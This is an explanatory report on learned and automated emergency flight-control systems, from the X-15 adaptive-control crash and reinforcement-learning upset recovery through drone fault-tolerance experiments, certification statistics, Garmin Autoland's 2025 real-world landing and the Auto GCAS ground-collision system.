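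On November 15, 1967, an X-15 drifted off its heading near the top of its climb and entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. An electrical disturbance and the pilot's apparent misreading of an instrument had contributed to the drift. The pilot, Michael Adams, got out of the spin into a steep dive, but the adaptive control system then began a large pitching oscillation. As the air thickened, the controls became more effective and the gain needed to fall, but the system kept it high. The oscillation grew until the aircraft broke up, killing Adams. The system had worked on many earlier flights, but its method of choosing the gain failed in a motion its designers had not planned for.

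In the 2000s, NASA flew an F-15 with a neural network that added corrections to the ordinary flight controls. Software simulated a jammed tail surface, a fault the engineers had chosen in advance, and pilots flew with the network on and off. The network made the aircraft more stable and brought its response closer to the intended one. But the network's corrections, which should have settled, kept changing as the pilots continued to manoeuvre.

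NASA's Learn-to-Fly software, which levelled the model aeroplane in Virginia, started without an aerodynamic model of the aircraft, according to Aerospace America. It began with a guess, moved all the control surfaces at once, measured the response and built an aerodynamic model as it flew. A human pilot had tried and failed to steady the same aircraft by remote control moments earlier. Because the software did not depend on a list of faults, its approach may suit severe damage better than training on more examples. But the tests used an uncrewed model aircraft, and on a full-size one the first wrong guess could be dangerous. Eugene Heim, a project leader, does not call the software artificial intelligence, partly because it has no higher-level function to manage the mission.

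Haitham Baomar and Peter Bentley of University College London (UCL) developed the Intelligent Autopilot System, which learned by imitation. According to the journalist Kelvey, its neural networks trained on data from professional pilots flying a Boeing 787 simulator. In 2021, the developers reported that the system stayed on the ideal approach path in simulated crosswinds of 50 to 70 knots, while the standard autopilot kept disconnecting.

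A stronger wind is a new value of a familiar condition. The comparison with an ordinary autopilot is also less one-sided than it sounds, because an ordinary autopilot disconnects beyond limits its designers set, even if another control law could continue. A simulated landing also does not show that the simulator is accurate in winds far stronger than those in which airliners normally land. Baomar, who has since founded a company in the field, told Kelvey that "the technology is ready", but this evidence does not support such a strong claim.

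### Recovering from an upset

Demir and colleagues at Turkish Aerospace, which makes the Hürjet jet trainer, trained a controller for a pilot-activated recovery system. The system returns the aircraft to level flight when a pilot who has lost control or become disoriented switches it on.

Their main difficulty was the reward. In the first version, it depended only on how close the aircraft was to having its wings and flight path level. For an error e, divided by a scale the engineers chose, this part of the reward was

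1 − e / (1 + e).

The reward is 1 when there is no error, 0.5 when the error equals the scale, and 0.1 when the error is nine times the scale. The controller learned to recover, but its commands oscillated, so the team added a penalty for changing them quickly. Too large a penalty made the controller do nothing. The controller would also have exposed pilots to strong negative g, the force that lifts a person out of the seat, until the team began ending any practice flight that went below −2 g.

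The controller then found a manoeuvre that experienced pilots would recognise. If the nose was high, it rolled the aircraft partly or fully upside down, let the nose drop while keeping the pilot pressed into the seat, and then rolled upright.

The team published two comparisons with a conventional controller. From a 45-degree climb and a 100-degree bank, the learned controller levelled the wings in about 6 seconds, while the conventional one took about 8. From a 60-degree climb and a 30-degree bank, the learned controller took about 8 seconds and the conventional one about 12. The learned controller also levelled the flight path, in 8 seconds in the first case and 10 in the second, but the conventional controller did not fully level it in either. Experts at the company that developed the learned controller preferred it, but their judgement of two examples is not enough to establish how often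 it fails.

This was at most a known problem with new values. The starting conditions used in training were meant to cover every possible upset, and the simulated aircraft had no fault. The history of the reward is more informative because it shows that the N+1 problem can return in another form. Engineers no longer have to list every recovery manoeuvre, but they still have to list everything a good recovery must avoid, and the first version of the reward did not include harm to the pilot's body.

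Two other simulation studies also used new starting conditions. Sayyed and Konar (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Design for Aircraft Recovery from Loss-of-Control Scenario*, trained a controller with 6,000 practice flights on a model of an F-18 research aircraft. They report satisfactory recoveries from spins that began in states absent from training. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) combined a learned controller with a conventional one and started 1,000 flights at random speeds, angles and rates of rotation. It describes this as an empirical check over the tested range, not an analysis of errors in the aerodynamic model, which damage to an aircraft would cause.

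### Stuck and swinging controls

Marquis and Farhood tested a fault that was absent from training. They simulated a small fixed-wing drone following curved paths at about 21 metres per second. During training, one aileron or the rudder sometimes stuck at the centre, or at a quarter or half of its maximum deflection in either direction.

The researchers compared two ways of giving a controller information about the fault. The simpler way was to add six numbers to the network's inputs, encoding which control surface had stuck and at what position. The other used a hypernetwork, a second network that uses the same six numbers to adjust the main one, in effect producing a different controller for each fault. One version, called FiLM, scales and shifts the signals inside the main network, and another, called LoRA, modifies its weights.

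For the first test, surfaces also stuck at positions between those used in training, which were new values of a known fault. For the second, a surface jumped to a different position every 0.2 to 1 second, for up to 10 seconds. The researchers called this flutter. Each test had 1,000 simulated flights. The rudder gave the clearest results, shown here as the largest distance from the intended path on each flight:

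| Controller | Stuck rudder, average | Stuck rudder, worst flight | Swinging rudder, average | Swinging rudder, worst flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 11.6 m | 36.8 m | 79.4 m | 159.9 m |
| FiLM hypernetwork | 9.6 m | 21.3 m | 18.7 m | 26.7 m |
| LoRA hypernetwork | 9.7 m | 21.6 m | 20.1 m | 29.9 m |

On average, the plain network handled the stuck rudder almost as well as the other two. The three would have looked similar if they had been tested only on faults that fell between the training examples. The plain network did much worse than the others with the swinging rudder, although it could return to the path once the rudder worked normally again. It coped better with swinging ailerons, perhaps because training had included aileron faults twice as often as rudder faults.

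Flutter was a new kind of fault, but it differed only mildly from those in training. The same six numbers describe a swinging rudder at any instant, so the hypernetworks could treat it as a series of stuck rudders. Those numbers could not describe a missing wingtip. The controllers also received the exact state of the fault at every moment, so the experiment did not test the kind of diagnosis that occupied the crew of Qantas 32 for so long.

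The results also depended on small design choices, such as LoRA's rank, a setting that controls how much the second network can change the first. Ranks of 32 and 64 worked well in the flutter test, but at 48 the drone strayed more than 150 metres. An engineer who tested only 32 and 64 might reasonably have assumed that the ranks between them were safe.

### RAYA and the order of priorities

Mahajan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAYA*, tested their system on a real 35-gram quadrotor. Its basic controller uses model predictive control. Many times a second, the software predicts the effects of possible command sequences over a short period, selects the one that best balances the control goals, carries out the first command and plans again.

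RAYA adds two learned parts to a conventional controller. One estimates how close the drone will come to failure in the next few moments. The other uses that estimate to adjust the controller's priorities, giving more weight to staying upright and less to staying on the path as the margin shrinks. The controller still chooses the commands, within fixed limits.

Each flight consisted of six figure-eight laps in the wind from two fans. In one condition, the drone carried a 3-gram attachment. In the other, the software cut the command to one motor by 40 percent. The controller had no information about either change. The team flew RAYA and three alternatives five times in each condition.

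| Controller | Flights completed with attachment | Average laps | Flights completed with weak motor | Average laps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary predictive control | 0 of 5 | 0.6 | 0 of 5 | 1.3 |
| With a conventional safety constraint | 0 of 5 | 1.2 | 0 of 5 | 3.7 |
| Learned estimate, applied after planning | 0 of 5 | 2.1 | 0 of 5 | 2.0 |
| RAYA | 5 of 5 | 6 | 5 of 5 | 6 |

On one of the flights with a weak motor, RAYA's drone touched the floor during the fourth lap and then recovered.

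The third controller is the most informative comparison because it also had a learned estimate of the danger. It planned normally, then tried to correct the command if the estimated danger was high. By then, more than nine in ten of the corrections it needed were beyond what the motors could do, because the plan had already used the thrust needed to make them.

If RAYA and an alternative were equally good, a result of five successes to none in one condition would occur by chance about once in 252 experiments. The difference is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74 percent.

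RAYA did much less well in simulation, where it survived 40.8 percent of 4,200 quadrotor flights, compared with 34.2 percent for ordinary control. The simulated disturbances ranged from ones that every controller could survive to ones that hardly any could, and RAYA helped most with those in between. The fan tests probably fell in that middle range.

The weak motor appears to have been a new kind of fault for the learned parts, which had trained on simulated disturbances to a healthy quadrotor. The attachment was also new, though its main effects, extra weight and drag, resemble a steady disturbance. RAYA does prioritize among goals to a limited extent, but engineers had chosen in advance which goals could give way. Success also required finishing all six laps, and the experiment did not include the option of landing after the first, as a pilot with a failing motor might have done.

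### When adaptation makes things worse

A controller that adapts in flight can adapt incorrectly. If a drone hits a branch and the software treats the impact as a steady wind, the drone will keep leaning into a wind that does not exist.

Tan and Tzoumas tried to prevent this. Their software keeps a running model of the force disturbing the drone. Every 0.02 seconds, it calculates the direction in which the model should change to fit the latest measurement, then compares that direction with the average of the last 20 directions and the average of the last 5. If the new direction matches neither average, the software leaves the model alone. If it matches only the average of the last 5, the software treats the change as lasting and replaces its record of the last 20. Otherwise, the software updates the model, making larger changes when the new direction is closer to the average of the last 20.

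The researchers simulated each case ten times, in flights lasting ten seconds. In one case, a steady push increased fivefold after two seconds, with a brief pulse at the moment of change. Another case had six pulses and no steady push. Each pulse was about as strong as gravity and lasted roughly a tenth of a second. The table gives the typical distance from the intended path.

| Method | Lasting change plus one pulse | Repeated pulses |
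|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1.812 m | 0.052 m |
| Adaptation at a constant rate | 0.929 m | 0.162 m |
| Selective adaptation | 0.478 m | 0.006 m |
| Predictive control with a conventional disturbance estimate | 1.921 m | 0.017 m |
| Predictive control with a learned disturbance model | 5.660 m | 0.022 m |

Constant adaptation halved the error after a lasting change but tripled it under repeated pulses. A designer who tested only the lasting change would have concluded that constant adaptation was always better.

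Selective adaptation did best in both cases, but the pulses suited it because they lasted about as long as its short memory, a tenth of a second. The system might treat a half-second gust as a lasting change, and the researchers give no proof that it stays stable. Their simulation also represents every event, from a gust to a motor fault, as a push on the drone, so the test was closer to changing the duration of a known disturbance than to introducing a new kind of fault.

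### Recovering from a collision

In *REFLEX*, Hermeler, Girardi and colleagues (2026) flew a soft-framed quadrotor into a wall. The frame survives the impact, but a standard autopilot often loses control afterwards, for a reason similar to the state-estimate failures in earlier crashes.

To guard against faulty readings, the autopilot rejects any velocity measurement that differs too much from the value it expects. But when the drone bounces off a wall, its velocity reverses within hundredths of a second. After impacts at 5 metres per second, the autopilot usually rejected the correct measurements for at least a second. In one test, the drone was moving backwards at more than 4 metres per second while the autopilot's velocity estimate stayed near zero.

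After the impact, REFLEX's learned controller levels the drone using only acceleration, rotation and the direction of gravity, which remain fairly reliable. After 0.3 seconds, the software resets its estimates of velocity and position, checks that they agree with new measurements, and returns control to the ordinary autopilot. Unlike Ingenuity's emergency landing, this sequence does not need a correct velocity estimate until after the reset.

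At 5 metres per second, REFLEX recovered from 19 of 22 impacts, while the standard autopilot recovered from 1 of 14. At 3 metres per second, REFLEX recovered from 9 of 11 and the autopilot from 10 of 15, too close to show a real difference with so few trials. REFLEX's three failures at 5 metres per second all came after it had returned control. The velocity estimate went wrong again in two of them, and the check missed an error in vertical speed in the third.

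These tests used new values of a type of event covered in training. The team had trained the controller on 1,306 states measured after 47 real collisions, along with more extreme invented ones. Cameras around the room also signaled when the drone had reached the wall and supplied its position and velocity, so recovery outdoors remains untested. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from learning, because the team did not test a conventional controller with the same reset, which might have done as well.

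Engineers chose the goal in each of these experiments, and the controllers only had to work out how to level an aircraft, follow a path or return to a point. The captain of Qantas 32 had to decide whether to risk a fire by keeping passengers aboard or risk injuries by evacuating them on the escape slides. The rewards used in these experiments would not help a controller make that choice.

### Why more flight data may not be enough

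One remedy is to train the controllers on records of more real flights. How well this works depends on how the rare events are distributed.

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of dangerous event, and each occurs independently once in a million flights. The chance of meeting one on a given flight is about 10,000 divided by a million, or one in a hundred. An airline that has recorded 100,000 flights will have about 1,000 such events in its data. Some are repeats, so the expected number of different kinds is

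10,000 × (1 − e^(−0.1)) ≈ 950,

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. More than 9,000 kinds are missing. On later flights, about nine in ten of the rare events will be of a kind that the records do not contain, even though rare events as a group are fairly common.

A million flights would record about 6,300 kinds, and three million about 9,500. Airlines worldwide fly more than that every year, so sharing data would help a lot in this example. It would help less if the events were rarer and more varied. Ten million kinds that each occur once in a billion flights would also affect one flight in a hundred, but 100,000 flights would record only about 1,000 of those kinds.

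A controller does not need an example of every kind of event if many kinds affect the aircraft in the same way, as with software that steers by engine thrust. The calculation is therefore most discouraging for decisions that depend on the details of an event, and less so for keeping the wings level. Simulation can add events that have never happened, but only if somebody thinks of them and the simulator models them correctly.

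### Three billion hours without a failure

Testing a finished controller against the certification limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion per flight hour, runs into a similar problem. If a controller fails at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing no failures in T hours is

e^(−r × T).

Showing with 95 percent confidence that a controller fails less than once per billion flight hours would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure. A controller that failed at exactly that rate would have only a 5 percent chance of passing such a test. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to complete it. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and any significant change to the software could mean starting again.

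Many simulators can run at once, and faster than real time, but simulated hours are useful for testing only if they include the right events in the right proportions. For example, three billion simulated hours without a swinging rudder would not have revealed the weakness of Marquis and Farhood's plain network.

Conventional software cannot pass such a test either, but regulators accept it on other grounds, which are hard to apply to a neural network.

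### How regulators treat learned components

The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, focuses on how engineers develop the software. They write down what it must do, link each part of the code to a requirement, and test that the code meets that requirement. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that the tests cover equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data.

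Engineers can trace the code that runs a neural network to specific requirements, but they can't do the same for the network's behaviour, because it comes from training. No single weight corresponds to the requirement "recover from a stuck rudder". Regulators therefore also have to assess the training data and validation methods. Developers have to establish where the model stops being reliable, which is difficult if performance can collapse between two settings that both work.

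Sanjiv Singh, who runs the drone software company Near Earth Autonomy, gave Kelvey a different reason. He said DO-178C does not suit networks that react differently to the same situation at different times. That is a serious objection to controllers that keep learning in flight, but it applies much less to a network with frozen weights, which normally gives the same output for the same input.

The FAA and EASA have not banned learned components, but both are still developing guidance for them, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics. Until they finish, companies that want to use these components in safety-critical roles must meet requirements written for conventional software. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for artificial intelligence separates systems that finish learning before approval from those that continue to learn in service. EASA's 2024 guidance dealt with systems that assist people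 or work alongside them, and left reinforcement learning for later. Researchers can test learned controllers under experimental arrangements, which are far from approval to carry passengers, and some have done so on aircraft larger than drones. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) cites flight tests of a control law that learned online, on an aircraft in the class covered by EASA's rules for large aeroplanes.

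Singh suggests a test like a driving test, in which the software would fly a set distance and perform standard manoeuvres. This could show basic competence but, given the three-billion-hour calculation, could not prove that catastrophic failures are extremely improbable. Human pilots pass similar tests, but examiners can reasonably assume that they also have general experience, which a network may lack.

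Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford University proposes working out the decisions before the flight. He told Aerospace America that powerful computers would calculate the best response to each combination of conditions, using hundreds of millions of cases to approximate the possibilities. Engineers could then inspect the responses before anyone relied on them. The software would also estimate how reliable each sensor was. If the indicated airspeed fell from 200 knots to zero in a second, it would give the new reading little weight. The responses would cover only the situations included in the model.

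In run-time assurance, a monitor can switch from the learned controller to a simpler backup, so engineers do not have to prove that the learned controller is safe in every situation. They must instead prove that the monitor will switch in time and that the backup can recover the aircraft.

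## Garmin Autoland: a narrow system in its first real emergency

Emergency software is also easier to certify if it has a narrow job and takes over only when the alternative is probably a crash. Garmin's Emergency Autoland, which lands a light aircraft when its pilot can no longer fly it, is scripted automation of this kind. It first landed an aircraft in a real emergency on December 20, 2025. The two pilots aboard were conscious and, according to their company, ready to take over if the system malfunctioned.

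### A lower standard for a last resort

In 1999, a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure, and its pilots stopped answering controllers. Nearly four hours later, the plane crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people aboard. That accident inspired Autoland, according to The Air Current, an aviation news publication. By about 2011, Garmin made most of the parts it needed for the system, including navigation units, digital autopilots and speech software. It began flight tests in 2014 and made its first fully automatic landing in early 2016. The FAA certified Autoland in May 2020 on the Piper M600, a single-engine turboprop.

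Airliners have long been able to land automatically in fog. Their systems need two or three autopilots, radar altimeters and navigation units, and special equipment at the airport. Garmin considered this too expensive for light aircraft, which often use small airports. It argued that Autoland did not have to meet the one-in-a-billion standard because it would take over only after the pilot could no longer fly. Phil Straub, the head of Garmin's aviation division, called this a "post-catastrophic" event. The FAA and EASA largely agreed. Neither Garmin nor the FAA would tell The Air Current which requirements had been relaxed.

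A made-up example shows why a lower standard can make sense. Suppose Autoland fails on one landing in 20, a rate nobody would accept on an airliner, and that without it, 90 of every 100 flights whose only pilot collapses would crash. With Autoland, 5 would crash. The argument holds as long as the system fails much less often than the people left on board would.

Passengers sometimes manage to land a plane when the pilot cannot. In 2024, a passenger landed a King Air C90A after the pilot had a fatal cardiac arrest, according to *NTSB: Passenger Safely Lands King Air C90A* (2026) in the trade publication AIN.

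### From the trigger to engine shutdown

Anyone aboard can start Autoland by pressing a guarded button. It can also start by itself. *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a safety notice from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, lists the triggers, which include a long period without any pilot input and unstable flight that makes the autopilot level the aircraft and hold it level for some time.

The remaining trigger is a loss of cabin pressure. A pressurised aircraft with Autoland must also have Emergency Descent Mode, in which the autopilot by default turns the aircraft 90 degrees left and descends to 15,000 feet. If nobody has switched this mode off by the time the aircraft reaches that altitude, Autoland starts. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland System* (2020), a notice to air traffic controllers, explains that the descent gives pilots who lack oxygen a chance to recover before Autoland takes over.

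Autoland takes control after a delay of up to 10 seconds if someone presses its button, or 2 minutes if it triggers automatically, depending on the aircraft. A pilot can cancel it during the delay or at any later time with the autopilot disconnect button.

The software infers incapacity from cabin pressure, the aircraft's motion or a lack of input, none of which measures whether the pilot is conscious. It therefore cannot distinguish an unconscious pilot from a healthy one who chooses not to cancel.

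Once active, Autoland sets the transponder to the emergency code, broadcasts a mayday and alerts Garmin by satellite. Unless terrain is close, it flies straight and level for 25 seconds to give controllers time to move other aircraft. It looks for an airport within 200 nautical miles, or within range of the remaining fuel if that is less. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* says the choice depends on weather, wind, runway length and whether the airport has a control tower. The airport must also have a published GPS approach, a path to the runway that an aircraft can follow by satellite navigation. The displays show passengers the route, and a button on the screen lets them talk to controllers.

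If the aircraft arrives too high, it circles down in a holding pattern. Autoland then lowers the flaps and landing gear, follows the GPS path, and uses a radio altimeter to time the flare, when the nose comes up just before touchdown. It steers along the centreline, brakes to a stop, and on some aircraft types shuts down the engines. Autoland broadcasts a warning that the aircraft is still on the runway.

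Autoland does not follow controllers' instructions or look for other aircraft, and it cannot abandon a landing if a vehicle is on the runway. Controllers therefore have to keep other traffic clear. Early versions also did not account for runway closures. Newer versions read digital closure notices, but the UK CAA warned in 2024 that not every aircraft had a newer version. In 2020 the FAA changed its rules so that an automated message from software could declare an emergency.

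### The flight from Aspen

The aircraft that Autoland landed in 2025 was a King Air B200, a twin turboprop built in 1984. A maintenance company had installed the system in February 2025, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. On December 20, two pilots took off without passengers from Aspen, Colorado, to reposition the aircraft for its operator, Buffalo River Aviation.

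The King Air suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. At that height, people without extra oxygen can think clearly for only a few minutes. Both pilots put on their masks. *Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* (Daleo) cites a CBS Colorado report that one of them told controllers about the problem. Emergency Descent Mode engaged, then Autoland, which selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

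Autoland then broadcast a message reporting "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes. As quoted in King Air Magazine, the message gave the aircraft's position as two miles south of the airport. If that position is accurate, the King Air spent most of the 19 minutes descending and lining up with the runway.

The pilots left the system on and monitored it. Max Trescott, a pilot and podcaster flying nearby, recorded one of them saying they could talk only on the emergency frequency. Someone else on the radio replied that the pilots would have to cancel Autoland to change frequencies. The King Air landed safely, and neither pilot was hurt.

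Buffalo River's chief executive, Chris Townsley, said the systems had engaged as designed and that reports of incapacitated pilots came only from the automated messages. He said the crew had kept Autoland on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. He also cited the system's "binary (all-or-nothing) function", which meant the crew could not use some parts without the others. The pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current published its account.

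Garmin called the flight the first use of Autoland "from start-to-finish in an actual emergency". A company spokeswoman said in AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026) that the system performed as expected and that Garmin was learning from the event.

The FAA was more reserved, telling The Air Current that it was investigating, that it had certified Autoland for emergencies "when pilots cannot operate the aircraft", and that it might update training and procedures. As of mid-October 2026, the FAA is not known to have published findings or changed its guidance as a result.

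### Able pilots and a system built for their absence

The flight was a success as a test of the software. Autoland chose an airport, flew there through difficult weather and stopped on the runway. It also freed the crew to monitor the aircraft. The captain of Qantas 32 similarly left the autopilot on while his crew worked through their checklists. Anna Dietrich, a consultant on aviation autonomy, told The Air Current that automating an entire task is generally safer than sharing it with a pilot, because it prevents mistakes such as selecting the wrong autopilot mode.

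It is much weaker evidence that Autoland saved anyone, since two able pilots on oxygen would probably have landed safely without it.

Critics object that the pilots used the system for something its designers had not intended. The flight manual limits Autoland to "emergencies resulting from pilot incapacitation". The FAA said that partially incapacitated pilots may also activate it, and that pilots must not use it outside an emergency. Neither statement makes clear what a healthy crew may do in a real emergency when the system has started by itself.

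The law probably protects the crew. US rules give the captain final authority over a flight and allow them to break any rule as far as an emergency requires. This emergency arguably did not require Autoland, since the pilots could have cancelled it and used the ordinary autopilot, but they would then have had to set up a new route and approach while dealing with ice, mountains and an unexplained failure.

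Whether the pilots chose the safer option depends on how well they could supervise the software. Suppose pilots flying the aircraft themselves would crash in one such emergency in 1,000. If they handed control to a system that fails on one landing in 20 and did not watch it, they would be 50 times as likely to crash. If they watched it and corrected 99 of every 100 failures, the risk would fall to one in 2,000, half the risk of flying themselves.

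Autoland makes that supervision difficult. The flight manual describes its operation only in outline and does not mention that it cannot abandon a landing. The Air Current could not establish whether any operator formally trained pilots to monitor it. Garmin designed the controls mainly for passengers, and Straub said one of its biggest worries was that frightened passengers would do things they shouldn't. The limited radio access makes sense for passengers, but it kept a trained crew from choosing its own frequency.

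The broadcast caused a separate problem. The UK CAA tells controllers to assume a medical emergency when Autoland is active. On this flight, the software's assessment of the crew's condition was wrong, and its standard messages could not report that the pilots were awake and monitoring.

Garmin could add a button that lets pilots confirm they are conscious, which could correct the message and restore the radio while the automatic landing continued. But the button would add another mode for crews to misunderstand and encourage able pilots to use Autoland more often. Regulators accepted a lower standard because the system was for flights that had already lost their pilots, so regular use by healthy crews would weaken the case for that standard.

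The Air Current judged that the pilots would almost certainly have taken the blame if the landing had gone wrong, even if they had lacked the information to supervise the system properly. It compared them to pilots of Cirrus light aircraft who use the built-in parachute, which lowers the whole aircraft to the ground. Some of those Cirrus pilots faced criticism because they might have been able to land normally. Cirrus now credits the parachute with saving 270 lives, and pilots have largely accepted it.

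IFATCA's *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a working paper from the international controllers' federation, supports emergency landing systems but notes that no international standard says how they should behave. It is also unclear who is responsible for keeping other aircraft away when software selects the flight path. In European research on single-pilot airliners, one team tested closing the runway to other traffic when the aircraft in distress was 25 nautical miles away, and another proposed closing it at 50. An aircraft flying at 150 knots would then close the runway for 10 or 20 minutes.

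The federation's paper also shows that people outside Garmin can misunderstand the system. It says Autoland can follow instructions from the collision-warning equipment that airliners carry, but the FAA and the UK CAA both say it cannot.

### What has to keep working

Autoland replaces the pilot but still needs most of the aircraft, as a comparison with earlier emergencies shows.

| What Autoland needs | A flight that lacked it |
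|---|---|
| Control surfaces that respond | United 232, after its hydraulic fluid drained away |
| Engine power for a normal approach | Air Transat 236, after both engines stopped |
| Nearly normal flaps, brakes and handling | Qantas 32, after its engine burst |
| Correct flight data | Qantas 72, with one faulty data unit |
| A reliable position from GPS | Ingenuity, whose camera lost track of the ground |
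| An open runway with a GPS approach | United 232, which landed on a closed runway |

The loss of pressure threatened the King Air's crew but left everything on this list intact. Ice was a greater danger to the aircraft itself, because it changes how a wing flies. The UK CAA says Autoland can switch on de-icing equipment only on some aircraft types, so on others an unconscious crew would have no protection from ice unless the equipment was already on.

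The published sequence has no step for gliding to a landing, which would require choosing a destination differently. The FAA says that if Autoland loses GPS, the aircraft flies straight ahead until the signal returns. This is sensible for a short interruption, but if the signal does not return, the aircraft will eventually run out of fuel.

Bad data could mislead Autoland during a landing, and a false signal could start it when nobody needs it. On September 14, 2024, an unidentified object struck the windscreen of a Cirrus Vision Jet approaching Austin, Texas. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2024) says the Autoland warning appeared when the jet was about 1,540 feet above the ground. The system took control 10 seconds later and kept it for about 10 seconds before it was switched off. The warning returned within 5 seconds, and Autoland took over again for 9 seconds.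 The pilot then landed normally.

The preliminary report does not give a cause, but two of the jet's three Autoland triggers are unlikely explanations. An emergency descent starts Autoland at 15,000 feet, and the aircraft was far below that. The autopilot's level mode starts it only after staying on for a minute, much longer than the gap between the two activations. The most likely source is therefore the overhead button or its wiring, unless the software was at fault.

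A false signal had already led to an accident on another Vision Jet. In November 2022, corroded electrical parts probably sent the autopilot a false signal that the pilot had activated the parachute, according to the NTSB findings in accidents.app's *Aviation Accident Summaries*. The autopilot switched to its parachute mode. The pilot, who probably did not recognise this and thought the aircraft was beyond recovery, deployed the parachute. He was unhurt, but the aircraft was badly damaged. The FAA later ordered owners to disable that autopilot mode. Each extra emergency system therefore adds a small risk to otherwise normal flights, and engineers have to weigh that risk against the rare flights the system might save.

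### One landing from 2,500 aircraft

Autoland has spread quickly since the Colorado flight. Garmin (2026) announced in October that more than 2,500 aircraft had it, up from about 1,700 when King Air Magazine reported on the landing. Nearly 250 of those aircraft received it as a retrofit, according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*. In 2026, regulators approved it for twin-engine jets for the first time, on the HondaJet Elite II and the Embraer Phenom 300EV. A rival, Skyryse, has announced a similar system for aeroplanes and helicopters, but regulators have not yet certified it.

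*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the King Air landing was still the only recorded real-world activation in mid-October 2026, evidently not counting the two brief activations over Austin.

One success in one attempt is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate as low as 5 percent. Most of the evidence that Autoland lands reliably therefore still comes from Garmin's own tests. Outside those tests, it is not known to have landed an aircraft whose pilot was unable to fly.

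## Automatic ground-collision avoidance and other backup controllers

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has already saved pilots who could not fly the plane, partly because it does much less than Autoland. It pulls up a fighter that is about to hit the ground, then gives control back to the pilot. Auto GCAS is a backup controller, a simpler controller that takes over when a monitor judges the main one, in this case the pilot, to be unsafe.

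### Rolling upright and pulling up

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. A hard turn can drain enough blood from the brain to make a pilot faint. Fabara (2012) reports that US Air Force F-16s had 34 such crashes between 1992 and 2004, which killed 24 people. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

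Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes software that predicts the aircraft's path from its position, motion and performance, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. Lockheed developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory over nearly three decades. It intervenes only at the last moment when a recovery would still clear the ground, rolling the wings level and then pulling up at about 5 g. It levels the wings first because pulling while upside down would steepen the dive. According to Air Force Reserve Command, it keeps pulling "until terrain clearance is assured". The pilot can override it at any point. On the F-35, according to the defence publisher Mönch, the software first prompts the pilot to act, takes over if there is no response, and returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path.

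The F-22 has a cruder version that ignores the terrain and uses a minimum altitude set by the pilot, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. In June 2020, an F-22 pilot flying on instruments concentrated on a display while the jet rolled to 135 degrees, past vertical, and its nose dropped. The software took over at 13,520 feet above sea level and about 600 mph. By the end of the recovery, the jet was about 2,600 feet above the ground.

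### Counting the saves

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, figures that one of its executives gave as a minimum, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Both counts include one more pilot than aircraft, presumably because one aircraft was a two-seater.

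Each count of saves depends on judging what would have happened without the software. That is fairly easy when the pilot was unconscious in a dive, as an Arizona student was when Auto GCAS rolled his F-16 upright. It is harder with the F-22. Popular Science found that the Air Force Safety Center counted three F-22 saves, while Lockheed counted only the one in Alaska. In one of the disputed cases, over the Gulf of Mexico in 2016, the software only sounded an alert at 1,540 feet, and the disoriented pilot flew the recovery. The alert may well have saved the aircraft.

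The laboratory also says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of these crashes. A list of saves cannot confirm that figure, because it leaves out any crashes of equipped aircraft.

Some F-16s crashed because they did not yet have Auto GCAS. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that two pilots died in the last two months of 2014, when the US Air Force had only just begun installing it. Taiwan's F-16s, which have older, analogue flight controls, still lacked it when one crashed into the sea in January 2026, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026). A month earlier, another Taiwanese pilot had fainted and dropped from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before a wingman's repeated radio calls woke the pilot. But Huang Yang-te, a former instructor, warned against blaming the January crash on the lack of Auto GCAS, because the system takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer and would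 not have worked if that computer had failed.

Something similar happened to an F-16 in South Korea that did have the system, when it lost part of its electrical power eleven seconds after takeoff. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the systems that failed in less than 30 seconds included Auto GCAS and the inertial navigation, which tracks position and attitude from the aircraft's own motion. The aircraft crashed. The magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024) reports that another F-16 crashed off the Korean coast in bad weather in December 2023, after its combined GPS and inertial unit and the backup both failed. The pilot ejected safely. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, so the navigation failure probably left it without the position data it needed.

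### Why waiting reduces false alarms

Fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose, and they would switch the software off if it interrupted them too often. The F-16's earlier ground-warning system, which could not take control, had "its share of nuisance alarms", according to a pilot's account on the website Fighter Sweep.

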